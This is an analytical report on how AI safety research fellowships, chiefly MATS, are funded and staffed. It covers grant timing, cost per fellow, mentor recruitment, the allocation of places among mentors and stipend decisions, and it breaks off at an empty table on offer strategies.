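# Mentor retention and cohort selection in AI safety fellowships under unstable funding

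## How AI safety fellowships are staffed and paid for

AI safety fellowships are research programs, usually a few months long, that place people early in their careers (fellows) with experienced researchers (mentors) who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. Most mentors supervise part-time alongside a job at an AI company or a research nonprofit. An organizing team finds the mentors, sorts the applications, rents the offices and pays the bills. Fellows pay no fees, so nearly all the money comes from a handful of charitable funders, who mostly commit it for one cohort or one year at a time.

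MATS has the fullest public record of these programs. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, described it in late 2025 as the largest AI safety research fellowship. It began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) held its money until MATS became an independent nonprofit in 2024. MATS called its fellows "scholars" until 2025, and most of its older documents use that word.

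### One cohort, from applications to extension

All the fellows in one run of a program make up a cohort. For the summer of 2026 MATS announced its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and partly in London. MATS chooses mentors first and then picks fellows to the mentors' specifications, mainly because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, as utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues (2024), in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, explained. (They are MATS staff, some writing under forum names.)

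MATS closed applications for Summer 2026 on January 18, more than four months before the June start. For the cohort that begins on January 19, 2027, it closed applications on September 6, ran its own tests that month, and gave mentors October and early November to interview and rank applicants. It sent offers in the first half of November. Organizers therefore advertise places well in advance and promise them about two months before fellows arrive, so funding that arrives in the opening week is too late for most of this work.

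Each fellow joins a stream, which consists of a mentor or mentoring team and their fellows. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings, but streams differ considerably. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group in Berkeley, fellows work in the center's offices, and two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors from Anthropic and elsewhere, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each works with the researcher who pitched their project.

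An hour a week is little supervision for someone new to research, and MATS partly makes up for this by employing research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. They replaced coaches, who kept what fellows told them confidential from mentors. In their account of Summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues wrote that strict confidentiality was plausibly giving up too much value, and MATS introduced research managers in the next cohort.

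Fellows write a research plan midway through the program and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can apply for an extension, which starts about two weeks later and funds another 6 to 12 months of research. MATS accepts roughly 80% of extension applicants, and it said in its call for Summer 2026 applicants that about 75% of all fellows continue. In a cohort of 120, that would mean about 90 people receiving stipends for months after the main program ends.

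A Summer 2026 MATS fellow received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for compute (processor time and model access for experiments), housing, meals and travel. The terms have since become more generous. According to MATS, fellows in the ten-week autumn cohort, which ended on December 4, received a monthly stipend of $5,000 and $8,000 a month for compute. For Winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute ceiling to $16,000 a month on technical tracks.

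### What a place costs

A place is one funded position for a fellow, and its cost can be calculated in two ways. The average cost is the program's total cost divided by the number of fellows. The marginal cost is what one more fellow adds to the cost of a running cohort, which already has its staff and much of what else it needs. Organizers tend to quote the marginal cost to donors, which is reasonable because donors can see what an extra gift will buy, but they can't use it to work out what running the program from nothing would cost.

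MATS has published both average and marginal costs per fellow. On its fundraising page on Manifund, a website where individuals can fund projects directly, MATS reported an average of about $35,000 per fellow, excluding staff time. It also listed marginal costs there for Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2024. In late 2024, Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional fellow for Summer 2025. A year later, the figure for the 2026 programs was $40,800.

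| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Stated cost per fellow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size, about 2022 | 30 | 5 | – | MATS |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About $35,000 (average, without staff time) | MATS |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | $22,400 (marginal, worked out afterwards) | utilistrutil and colleagues; MATS |
| Summer 2024 | – | – | $24,400 (marginal, estimated beforehand) | MATS |
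| Summer 2025 | About 100 | – | $35,000 (marginal, estimated beforehand) | Kidd; Kidd |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | $40,800 (marginal, estimated beforehand) | MATS; Kidd |

(For Winter 2023–24 the retrospective has 20 mentors in its opening and 23 in its list of names.)

The earlier $35,000 figure is an average cost and the later one is a marginal cost, so the cost of a place did not stay flat between 2023 and 2025, even though the figures match. The marginal cost rose by about 80% from Winter 2023–24 to 2026. MATS has not published a breakdown, so any estimate of how much of the rise came from compute, housing or anything else is a guess.

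Even the $40,800 figure is probably out of date. For Summer 2027, MATS is offering each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute, which comes to $43,200 before housing and meals if fellows use the whole compute budget. The $40,800 figure also presumably excludes the extension. At the autumn 2026 rate of $7,680 a month, the stipend alone for a six-month extension is about $46,000, more than the quoted cost of a place in the main program.

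Staffing has changed even more than cost. By Summer 2026 the program had four times as many fellows and twenty times as many mentors as it started with, so the ratio fell from six fellows per mentor to just over one. Some of the growth in mentors may come from how they are counted, since a team like the megastream has many co-mentors who share projects. Still, organizers had to persuade many more busy people to mentor a cohort in 2026 than in 2022.

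### Who pays

Nearly all of MATS's cash donations in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money Coefficient Giving directs. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work outside the AI companies. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a dated list of donations, shows $20.9 million in cash for the year. About $15.5 million came from Coefficient Giving and $4.6 million from Good Ventures, which together make up 96% of the total.

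The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second-largest funder in the public record of several programs, far behind the largest. It advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, software combines their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $289,000 for MATS, enough for about eight more fellows at $35,000 each.

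An award from this fund can include a speculation grant, which is an advance that an applicant can receive before the round ends, or a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. PIBBSS, which runs its own fellowship, was recommended for $1,014,000 in the same round, of which $994,000 was a matching pledge. For AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper program, the pledge was $110,000 out of $200,000. An organizer who budgets for the full amount is relying on donations that have not yet been made.

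Small donors fund MATS mostly through Manifund. Their gifts paid for 8.5 extra fellows in Winter 2023–24, more than an eighth of that cohort, and by late 2024 Kidd estimated the total at about 11. The 2025 accounts list Manifund at $10,400.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and made many small grants, used to support both fellowship programs and individual fellows who continued after the main program. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the same grantmakers work, lists the second MATS cohort among the projects those grantmakers funded. In August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they are closing it.

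### Runway grants and cohort grants

A runway grant covers an organization's staff and fixed costs for a period, while a cohort grant pays for a particular group of fellows. The two can be similar in size, and an organization can have a runway grant without a cohort grant. When it had eight full-time staff, MATS told donors on Manifund that a new Open Philanthropy grant gave it 12 months of runway but did "not include the cost of running another cohort." With only a runway grant, a team can recruit mentors and read applications, but it cannot offer fellows stipends or housing.

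Most of Open Philanthropy's early support for MATS took the form of cohort grants. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort alone. Later funding covered a slightly longer period. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* (2024) records two grants, totaling $3,382,029, for the sixth and seventh cohorts together. MATS's own list shows the same total from Open Philanthropy, with $3,000,000 on June 11, 2024 and $382,029 on November 15. Open Philanthropy dates the money to a single month, but MATS seems to have received it in two parts, five months apart.

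A single fellowship place could also require grants to two organizations. In Winter 2023–24, MATS provided the office and housing and reimbursed travel and compute, while another charity, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends out of its own grants. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) again recommended a grant to AI Safety Support for the program, this time for $2,381,609.

### Late, reduced and unrenewed grants

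"Unstable funding" covers at least three different problems, and they do not hit the same part of the cycle.

A late funding decision first affects mentor recruitment, which happens earliest, and then the application dates. While raising money for Summer 2024, MATS published a partial list of mentors and said it hoped to announce more as it confirmed more funding. It already had 1,220 applicants. The timing looks even tighter for Summer 2023. Open Philanthropy dates its support for that cohort to June 2023, and the fellows began training on June 5. This only suggests a late decision, since a funder may commit weeks before the date in its records.

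When a fellowship receives a smaller grant than it requested, it cuts the number of places. For MATS's third cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI and gave AI Safety Support $1,538,000. For the fourth, in Summer 2023, the corresponding grants were $428,942 and $1,240,840, less than half the previous total. Neither MATS nor Open Philanthropy has published the amount MATS requested, and BERI may have had money left over, so the drop does not prove that Open Philanthropy refused a larger request. However, Rocket and colleagues described Summer 2023 as funding-constrained, and utilistrutil and colleagues wrote the same of the following winter, when MATS could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted and had to ration places among the mentors.

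The only way left for MATS to fund more fellows was to spend less on each one. It cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for Winter 2023–24, after a survey in which many alumni said they would have come for less. By its own estimate, this made room for about 18 more fellows. MATS also chose to keep little money in reserve. Utilistrutil and colleagues called this approach "greedy", meaning that MATS would rather fund one more fellow now than save a significant sum for a later cohort. That is easy to defend when good applicants are being turned away, but it also means that a smaller grant reduces the number of places almost immediately.

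When a fellowship's grant is not renewed, the current cohort is unaffected, but the organizer has to decide whether to run another and can't tell mentors who might return anything definite. There is no record of this happening to MATS's main program, though AI Safety Camp, which has run on very little money, has come closer. The MATS extension was more vulnerable to losing a funder. In 2023, MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants to the extension, partly based on whether they had found their own funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. It used the same criterion for the extension that began in April 2024. If either funder had stopped giving then, individual fellows would have lost their funding halfway through their projects. MATS now advertises the extension as fully funded.

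In late 2025 Kidd wrote that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and was raising money for cohorts of 120 fellows, an additional autumn program, and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. The autumn program has since taken place, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year. MATS is no longer short of money, but its most detailed retrospectives date from the years when it was. It still depends on a single funder, as do other fellowships. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also lists $2,344,072 for the 2025 fellowships of ERA, a separate program, so a change in its priorities could leave several fellowships short of money in the same season.

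## Recruiting mentors before funding is confirmed

Organizers need mentors before almost anything else, because applicants choose which stream to apply to and mentors select the fellows. But funders want to know who the mentors will be before deciding how much to give, and researchers want to know how many fellows the grant will cover before agreeing to mentor, so neither group can get a firm answer until the other decides.

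### How the mentor list and the grant depend on each other

In practice, organizers have to approach mentors before funders. They ask researchers whether they would mentor in a cohort that has no budget yet, and how many fellows they would want. They then take the names of those willing to funders, who decide how much to give partly based on that list. Once the amount is set, the organizers tell each mentor how many fellows the budget allows. If the grant is smaller than the organizers hoped, a researcher who had planned a project for three people may get one fellow, or none. If that researcher then drops out, the cohort loses one of the mentors the funder thought it was funding.

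MATS has described funding and mentor recruitment as depending on each other. In its retrospective on Winter 2023–24, MATS wrote that the number of fellows depends on its funding, "which is somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program." In its appeal for Summer 2024, MATS tied further mentor announcements to further funding.

The "somewhat" matters because this is an organizer's impression of its funders. In their own statements, donors have pointed to former fellows at least as much as to mentors. Nathan Labenz, who has recommended MATS for funding as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hosts The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. Kidd was interviewed on it in January 2026 for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz praised the "who's who roster of mentors" in his introduction, but he recalled that during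 his research for the fund, people told him how important MATS was as a way into the field. Tristan Hume, a Manifund donor whom MATS singled out for thanks after Winter 2023–24, explained his support on MATS's fundraising page by citing Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who later co-founded Apollo Research.

An established program can raise at least some of its money by citing alumni like Hobbhahn, even before it has recruited any mentors. A new program has no alumni, so its mentors' names presumably matter more to funders.

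Funders who trust how an organizer picks mentors could also commit money before the mentors are chosen. For Winter 2024–25, MATS had outside advisors rate everyone who applied to mentor, then published an account of the procedure, partly so that potential funders could trust it. Some of the advisors came from grantmaking organizations, so people on the funding side had a say in who mentored. One reader objected that outsiders could check very little from summary statistics about anonymous advisors, and MATS later named most of them. It is unknown whether any funder committed earlier as a result.

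### What mentoring costs and what mentors get from it

For Winter 2023–24, MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, and 95% said the time would come out of their own projects. With at most 23 mentors in the cohort, that is all but one of those who answered. MATS also asked how they would have spent the winter if they had not been mentoring. For 74%, mentoring had taken time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and 26% would have spent some time on projects they had no room for during the program. These answers show that mentoring takes time from mentors' other projects, but not how many hours.

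The hours depend heavily on how a mentor organizes the work. For Summer 2026, one mentor on MATS's list offered each fellow an hour alone every week, plus a two-hour meeting for the whole group. Each extra fellow adds an hour to that mentor's week, but the group meeting takes the same time however many attend. Neel Nanda, who runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, puts his fellows in pairs. His plan for Winter 2026, described in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, was to take about eight fellows and give each pair an hour and a half a week, or about six hours in all. If he got seven places instead of eight, he would presumably save no time, and one fellow would have no partner. Some mentors therefore can't give just a rough number when asked how many fellows they would take.

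Much of the work also comes before the cohort starts. Nanda's applications closed on August 29, and he promised decisions by September 16. About 32 people then joined a five-week online trial, with stipends, from September 29. He chose his final group on November 6, and the in-person program began on January 5. A funder who decided in December would have been in time for the in-person program but more than two months late for the trial stipends. A rejection in December would have wasted most of an autumn's work by Nanda and the 12 hours or more that each applicant had spent on a research task.

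A shortage of money can make mentoring take more of mentors' time. In Winter 2023–24, MATS could only afford programming tests for 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor complained to MATS of mixed messages about coding interviews, because the mentor had spent time choosing applicants to interview and then no interviews took place.

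Research managers save mentors some time. The median mentor in that cohort credited them with four extra productive hours over the whole program and valued the service at $3,000. By comparison, meeting a single fellow for an hour a week takes ten hours over a ten-week program.

MATS asked mentors what they had hoped to get from mentoring and what they actually got. The most common benefits were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. Slightly more mentors reported the first two benefits than had expected them, but "many fewer" reported that mentoring had advanced their own projects. MATS believed this was mainly because first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23, expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks. That is plausible, but MATS did not compare new and returning mentors' answers. The wording of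 the questions also suggests that mentors recalled their hopes after the program, when disappointment might have affected their answers.

Individual answers varied a lot. One mentor had a benchmarking project under way that would not otherwise have existed. Another thought the research output mattered less than the mentoring practice, which had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. Vanessa Kosoy, a returning mentor, had found someone to hire for her research agenda through the previous cohort. The benefit to a mentor's own agenda often seems to come after the main program, through an extension or a job. If so, mentors who want research help need funding that lasts well beyond ten weeks, but in 2024 the extension still depended on fellows finding their own grants.

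Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 among fellows. Both scores are good, but the survey left out researchers who declined to mentor because nobody could tell them how many fellows they would get, so it can't show how many mentors this uncertainty puts off. The results still give organizers a reason to be careful about what they promise. New mentors will probably get the mentoring experience, but those who sign up for ten weeks of progress on a favorite project may well not come back.

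### Mentors at companies and mentors at nonprofits

How funding trouble affects mentors depends a lot on who employs them. The analysis below is partly inference, because mentors have written much more about their fellows than about their arrangements with their employers.

At a company such as Google DeepMind or Anthropic, a mentor's salary comes from revenue and investors, so a philanthropic funder's decision doesn't affect it. At a research nonprofit, the salary usually comes from grants, often from the same small group of funders that pays for the fellowships. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that nonprofits struggle to match company pay because Coefficient Giving's pockets "aren't as deep as the collective might of US venture capitalism". He put pay for a junior engineer at a frontier company at around $350,000, and for a research scientist at the nonprofit FAR AI at between $100,000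 and $170,000, though he thought FAR AI might have raised it since. An hour of mentoring therefore costs a company more, but a bad year for grants can both reduce the number of fellows and put a nonprofit mentor's own job in doubt.

Who has to approve the time is less clear. Some companies are involved as organizations, not just through individual mentors. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a joint stream under the company's name, with a shared list of projects that each have a primary mentor and sometimes a secondary one. Anthropic runs the session at which researchers pitch projects to the megastream's fellows. Both arrangements probably need a manager's consent. Company involvement helps organizers because a colleague can take over if a mentor becomes too busy, but the company can also change its plans for reasons unrelated to the fellowship. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of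 Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that Google DeepMind's main safety team now focuses "more on landing things in production". They were not writing about mentoring, but product deadlines presumably reduce the time staff have for fellows.

At a small nonprofit, the mentor may also be the person who approves the time for mentoring. Hobbhahn, whom Kidd named among MATS's mentors, helped found the organization he works for. Mentors in this position can probably agree sooner, but they also have to set aside all other work, including supervising fellows, if the nonprofit's own grant falls through.

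If an organizer cuts the cohort, a company mentor loses research help and a chance to watch potential recruits work over several months. Nanda's experience suggests that this is very valuable. By his account, seven of his former fellows now do interpretability research at frontier companies, and one of them, Arthur Conmy, works for him and leads a team. On Manifund, Nanda told MATS's donors he had mentored many more people than he would have on his own. Still, he would keep his team and salary without a cohort, and some companies have another route to junior researchers, such as Anthropic's own fellows program.

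Losing its fellows would probably affect the Alignment Research Center more. According to MATS, fellows there typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their research, and most contribute to several projects. In a group that small, three or four fellows are a noticeable part of the summer workforce. The center may also have already set aside desks and projects for them.

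### Whether mentors are plentiful

There is some evidence that mentors are easy to replace, in which case none of this would matter much. In late 2024, when MATS was still raising money for Summer 2025, Kidd told its donors that 48 people had already expressed interest in mentoring. Eventually 115 applied, up from 87 for the previous winter, and in early 2026 Kidd estimated that mentor applications were growing by about half every year. At least at MATS, unconfirmed funding does not stop researchers from expressing interest in mentoring.

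But putting a name down takes little effort, and it's unclear how many of the 48 went on to mentor. The preceding winter better shows what happens between application and commitment. MATS wanted 80 fellows and had far more prospective mentors than it could use, but some of the mentors it chose took fewer fellows than it offered them. It gave the spare places to other mentors and called on its waiting list, but was "not as successful at onboarding additional mentors and scholars as we hoped" and finished with 77 fellows. That shortfall was small, but it would probably have been larger if the organizers had also been waiting for funding to be confirmed, since people on a waiting list make other plans.

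Funders may also care more about who the mentors are than about how many there are. MATS accepted one applicant after the date when it had expected to finalize its mentors, because that person was very prominent in the field. An organizer who has named such a person to a funder can't simply replace them with the next applicant.

MATS has a surplus of mentors even though there is a shortage elsewhere. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that safety organizations can't take on more people because they lack senior researchers to mentor and supervise them. Many researchers want to mentor for MATS, the largest and best-known program, which sends them applicants, arranges housing and supplies a research manager. A smaller program that offers less help and has no confirmed budget should not expect 48 of the same people to volunteer.

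### What organizers can offer before they have the money

The smallest commitment an organizer can ask for is an expression of interest. MATS collected these through a form for Winter 2023–24, and its executives reviewed the responses. Their criteria included how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of the person, and how the person would otherwise spend the time. A form like this lets organizers show funders a pool of names without making any promises. MATS now collects names early, and during 2026 it was taking mentor applications for both Winter and Summer 2027, which could also let it offer the later cohort to someone it can't fit into the earlier one. But the researchers haven't agreed to anything either, so they are free to fill the time with other work, and a funder who is paying for specific people will discount the list.

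A provisional commitment requires more of mentors, who agree to take part if the money comes through and say how many fellows they would take. MATS used part of this approach in Winter 2023–24, when mentors stated the maximum number of fellows they would accept and MATS allocated places up to those limits. A maximum keeps mentors from getting too many fellows, but it doesn't help a mentor who needs two and gets one. Organizers would do better to ask for a minimum as well, and to set a date after which mentors are free to withdraw. The arrangement still fails if the funder decides after that date, and the mentors with the most other offers will probably leave first.

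Naming mentors in batches is the approach MATS has used most openly. In mid-2025, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* gave a "current confirmed list" of 46 mentors for Winter 2026, when only Nanda's stream was open to applicants. While applications for Summer 2026 were open, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had some 50 or 60 mentors lined up, and MATS later announced 100. MATS was well funded by then, so a partial list does not necessarily mean that funding is short. Some mentors take longer to confirm. That may also have been true in Summer 2024, though MATS itself linked that partial list to funding.

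When a program adds mentors in batches, early applicants can't choose mentors who join later, and late mentors may have a weaker set of applicants to pick from. MATS's current application process reduces this problem. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first choose broad research areas, called tracks, and apply to individual streams only at the next stage. MATS can therefore start sorting applicants before it has a complete list of mentors, though it may not have designed the process for that purpose.

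Recruiting mentors before funding is confirmed can also weaken the overall mix of research. MATS wants a varied set of research bets and has pointed out that the value of each mentor depends on who else it has already selected. Organizers who announce 20 mentors and then learn that they can afford 22 can only add two to the list, but they might have picked a different 22 if they had known the number at the start.

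An organizer could address the mentor's worry most directly by promising each mentor at least one fellow, whatever happens with the rest of the money. MATS already gathers some of the information this would take, since its advisors for Winter 2024–25 could record the smallest number of fellows each mentor applicant should have. But at the marginal cost of Winter 2023–24, one place for each of 23 mentors would have cost about $515,000 and filled a little over a third of the cohort. For Summer 2026, one place for each of 100 mentors would cost about $4.1 million and fill five-sixths of the cohort, or less if some mentors share fellows. As the number of fellows per mentor has fallen toward one, guaranteeing a minimum has become almost the same as funding the whole program.

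An organizer can only make that promise if it already has the money, and a runway grant is not enough. MATS tended to spend what it had on the next cohort, which made a guarantee even harder. A simpler remedy is for funders to commit to more than one cohort at a time. The grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to AI Safety Support in May 2024 covered both the Summer 2024 cohort and the one the following winter. When MATS chose mentors for that winter, it was still asking donors for more money, but it already had some of the funding.

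## Deciding how many fellows to admit and which mentors get them

### From a budget to a number of places

An organizer can calculate how many fellows to admit by subtracting fixed costs, such as salaries, from the budget and dividing the rest by the marginal cost per fellow. For example, a hypothetical program with $3 million, fixed costs of $900,000 and a marginal cost of $35,000 can admit 60 fellows. If its funder gives 10% less, the fixed costs stay the same, so it can admit only 51 fellows, or 15% fewer.

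Before its Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS told donors that it had money for about 50 fellows and 23 mentors. It said it could take another 10 to 15 fellows at $21,000 each, and that up to seven more researchers were interested in mentoring. The cohort ended up with 63 fellows, but MATS's retrospective still lists 23 mentors, so the extra money seems to have gone mainly to admitting more fellows.

Small donors gave MATS about $190,000, which paid for 8.5 places at $22,400 each. Calling these places "extra" assumes that no larger funder would have paid for them. Nobody can check that assumption, but it is reasonable because MATS was turning away people its mentors wanted. At the marginal cost Kidd quoted for 2026, the same donations would pay for fewer than five places.

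### Dividing places among mentors

Most mentors in Winter 2023–24 got fewer fellows than the maximum they had asked for. MATS's executives gave each place to the mentor with whom they thought one more fellow would add the most value, up to that mentor's maximum. MATS explained that an experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a less experienced one got a first, but that a new mentor's first fellow could add more value than an experienced mentor's eighth.

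An invented example with three mentors shows how this works. The numbers are the organizer's guesses at how much good each additional fellow would do.

| Mentor | First fellow | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, experienced, wants four | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| B, experienced, wants two | 8 | 6 | – | – |
| C, new, wants two | 5 | 3 | – | – |

With six places, the organizer takes the six highest numbers, so A gets three fellows, B gets two and C gets one, for a total of 45. Giving every mentor two fellows would produce 41. With five places, C gets nobody and drops out of the program, while A and B keep the same number of fellows. Under this rule, a budget cut takes fellows from the mentors closest to the cutoff, who will often be new.

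The method finds the best division only if each additional fellow is worth less than the one before. Suppose C's project needs two people, so the first fellow is worth 1 and the second 11. An organizer handing out six places one at a time would never give C a first fellow, and the total value would be 44. Giving C two fellows, instead of giving A a fourth and B a second, would raise the total to 46. Organizers should therefore treat a pair as a single item when a mentor works with pairs, as Nanda does.

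A harder problem is that the values MATS executives assigned are guesses. MATS has not published them, and it has acknowledged that a mentor's worth depends on who else is in the program. The limits on fellows per mentor were also somewhat flexible, since two mentors received more than the maximum they had stated.

### Spending everything on the next cohort

MATS has a "greedy" policy of not saving significant sums for later cohorts, mainly because of the quality of the people it rejects. MATS wrote that those who narrowly miss a place are "generally quite talented", so saving money means turning away someone good. Saving also delays when fellows enter the field, and a funder who sees a large reserve may give less next time.

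The case against the greedy policy is that MATS compares the value of one more fellow across mentors when it divides places, but doesn't make the same comparison across cohorts. A program that can afford 80 fellows this winter and 40 next summer could instead save some of the winter money and admit 60 each time. It would give up the last 20 people it would have chosen in winter, and the 20 it gained in summer would be stronger candidates or would work with mentors who had more use for them.

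As it turned out, saving would have been a mistake. MATS lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Even counting the $2.4 million that AI Safety Support received for the program in 2024, donations more than doubled. Places also became more expensive, so saved money would have bought fewer of them. But MATS could not have known this in 2023, and a program whose only large funder is reconsidering its priorities has much more reason to save.

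### The Winter 2024–25 mentor selection

A year later, MATS had to choose among far more mentors. The 87 researchers who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25 each told MATS how many fellows they expected to take on average, and their answers added up to 223. MATS expected to admit about 80.

MATS listed around 100 possible advisors and invited about 30 of them. Twelve were available, from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each advisor mostly rated applicants in their own field. They scored each applicant out of 10 and recorded their confidence and any conflict of interest. They could also suggest the minimum and ideal number of fellows for that applicant to mentor. The median applicant got four ratings, and all but one, who had applied late, got at least three.

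MATS generally accepted mentor applicants who averaged 7 or higher, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cut-offs both to get highly rated mentors and to end up with about 80 fellows. A score of 6.5 could therefore have been enough in a year with more places, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the advisors thought a researcher unfit to mentor.

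MATS used the advisors' scores and recommended numbers to decide how many fellows each mentor got. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from their previous fellows and from research managers. This is more systematic than having executives estimate the value of every additional fellow, but a score out of 10 describes the mentor as a whole. A researcher could mentor one fellow very well but four poorly, and only the advisors' recommended numbers would reflect that.

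| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control (supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do) | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can and will do) | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency (how AI agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 77 |

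(The published breakdown of applicants is one short of 87.)

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, at 29%, compared with 61% for oversight and control. The low rate was partly deliberate, because MATS had decided after the previous winter that interpretability took up too much of the program. But the seven interpretability mentors who were accepted received more fellows each than mentors in any other area. Governance mentors received the fewest, at just over one each. Kidd later told The Cognitive Revolution that the selection committee, which includes many governance researchers, has tended to rate governance applicants relatively low.

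The reader who objected to the unnamed advisors wanted either more detail or a list of names. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared this to anonymous peer review, which lets reviewers be candid without fear of reprisals. The reader answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in science and has an unimpressive record, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

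MATS eventually named ten of the twelve advisors, including Nanda and Hobbhahn, with their agreement. All ten advised again for Summer 2025, alongside others. The names made the process easier to judge and revealed a conflict of interest that the summary statistics had hidden, because some advisors were also MATS mentors. MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves, but advisors who wanted fellows could still rate other people competing for the same 80 places. With a median of four ratings per applicant, one harsh score could matter. There is no sign that anyone abused this. By early 2026 Kidd put the committee at 20 to 40 people, which should reduce each person's influence if applicants now get more ratings.

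### Paying fellows less to admit more

The cut from $40 to $30 an hour for Winter 2023–24 lowered the stipend for full-time work from $6,400 to $4,800 a month. MATS based the cut on a survey that asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average answer was $13.50 an hour. About 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the average among the others was $21.79. Paying $30 an hour would have been enough for 85%.

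MATS pointed out two weaknesses in these answers. Alumni know how much they got out of the program, which applicants have to guess. The survey also has survivorship bias, because anyone who found the stipend too low never became an alumnus. MATS added that both caveats would apply at any stipend, which is true but doesn't make the answers more reliable.

Survivorship bias affects this decision less than it might seem to. If earlier cohorts received about $40, the survey missed people who would have refused $40. To judge a cut to $30, an organizer needs to know about people who would accept $40 but refuse $30, and the survey included them. They are the remaining 15%, which would be about nine people in a cohort of 63. MATS would have had to replace them with its mentors' next choices.

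Hindsight is harder to dismiss, since it probably made alumni name lower figures than they would have as applicants. The people who would refuse the lower stipend may also be unusually good, because strong engineers have well-paid alternatives. MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional fellows, so losing even two or three of them could outweigh many extra places. It had heard of only one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend, but people who don't apply seldom explain why. It helped MATS that Constellation, a Berkeley office that ran its own programs that winter, then chose the same rate, so applicants could not get a better stipend there.

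In a later survey, 72 alumni of the first four programs responded, 46% of those eligible, and 30% said they would have come without a stipend, close to the earlier result. MATS gives the Summer 2023 stipend there as $4,800 a month, which would mean there had been no cut. This is probably a mistake, since $4,800 is the figure for the following winter. The $6,400 a month that MATS is offering for Winter 2027 is again $40 an hour, before adjusting for inflation.

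MATS estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more fellows. It has not published its calculation, but simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Over ten weeks, a fellow received $12,000 at the new rate and would have received $16,000 at the old one. If the stipend budget was fixed, the money that paid 63 fellows would have paid 47 at the old rate, or 16 fewer. MATS also paid 24 people $4,800 each to take part in Nanda's online training, and presumably would have paid them $6,400 each before the cut. Including them brings the saving to about $290,000, enough for 18 fellows at $16,000 each.

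A fellow also needs housing, meals and a desk. If the $22,400 marginal cost includes the stipend, it would have been $26,400 at the old stipend rate, and $290,000 would have paid for 11 fellows. At the $35,000 average cost for Summer 2023, the same money would have paid for about eight. Counting the full cost of a place therefore cuts MATS's estimate roughly in half.

Which calculation is right depends on whether the stipend money could be spent on anything else. AI Safety Support paid the stipends, and Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 to it for that winter's program. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) records two other grants, totaling $2,641,368, to BERI for MATS. At $30 an hour, the $732,631 would have covered the training stipends and about 51 fellows, close to the roughly 50 that MATS said it could fund before its appeal. Open Philanthropy doesn't describe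 the grant as being for stipends alone, so the match may be a coincidence. In any case, 18 more fellows would have needed about $187,000 from elsewhere for costs other than stipends, so the estimate of 18 holds only if MATS had that money to spare. MATS also noted that its budget was not really fixed, since donors might give more if each fellow's place cost less.

### When the funder decides after offers go out

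An organizer often has to make offers before knowing the final budget. Suppose a program has confirmed funding for 60 places at $40,000 each and an even chance of a grant for 20 more, with the funder's decision due two weeks after offers go out. Suppose also that 12 of the next 20 candidates would still be available after two weeks on a waitlist, and 15 after two weeks holding an offer conditional on the grant. These numbers are invented, and an organizer should replace them with their own.

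| Approach | Fellows if the grant comes | Fellows if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
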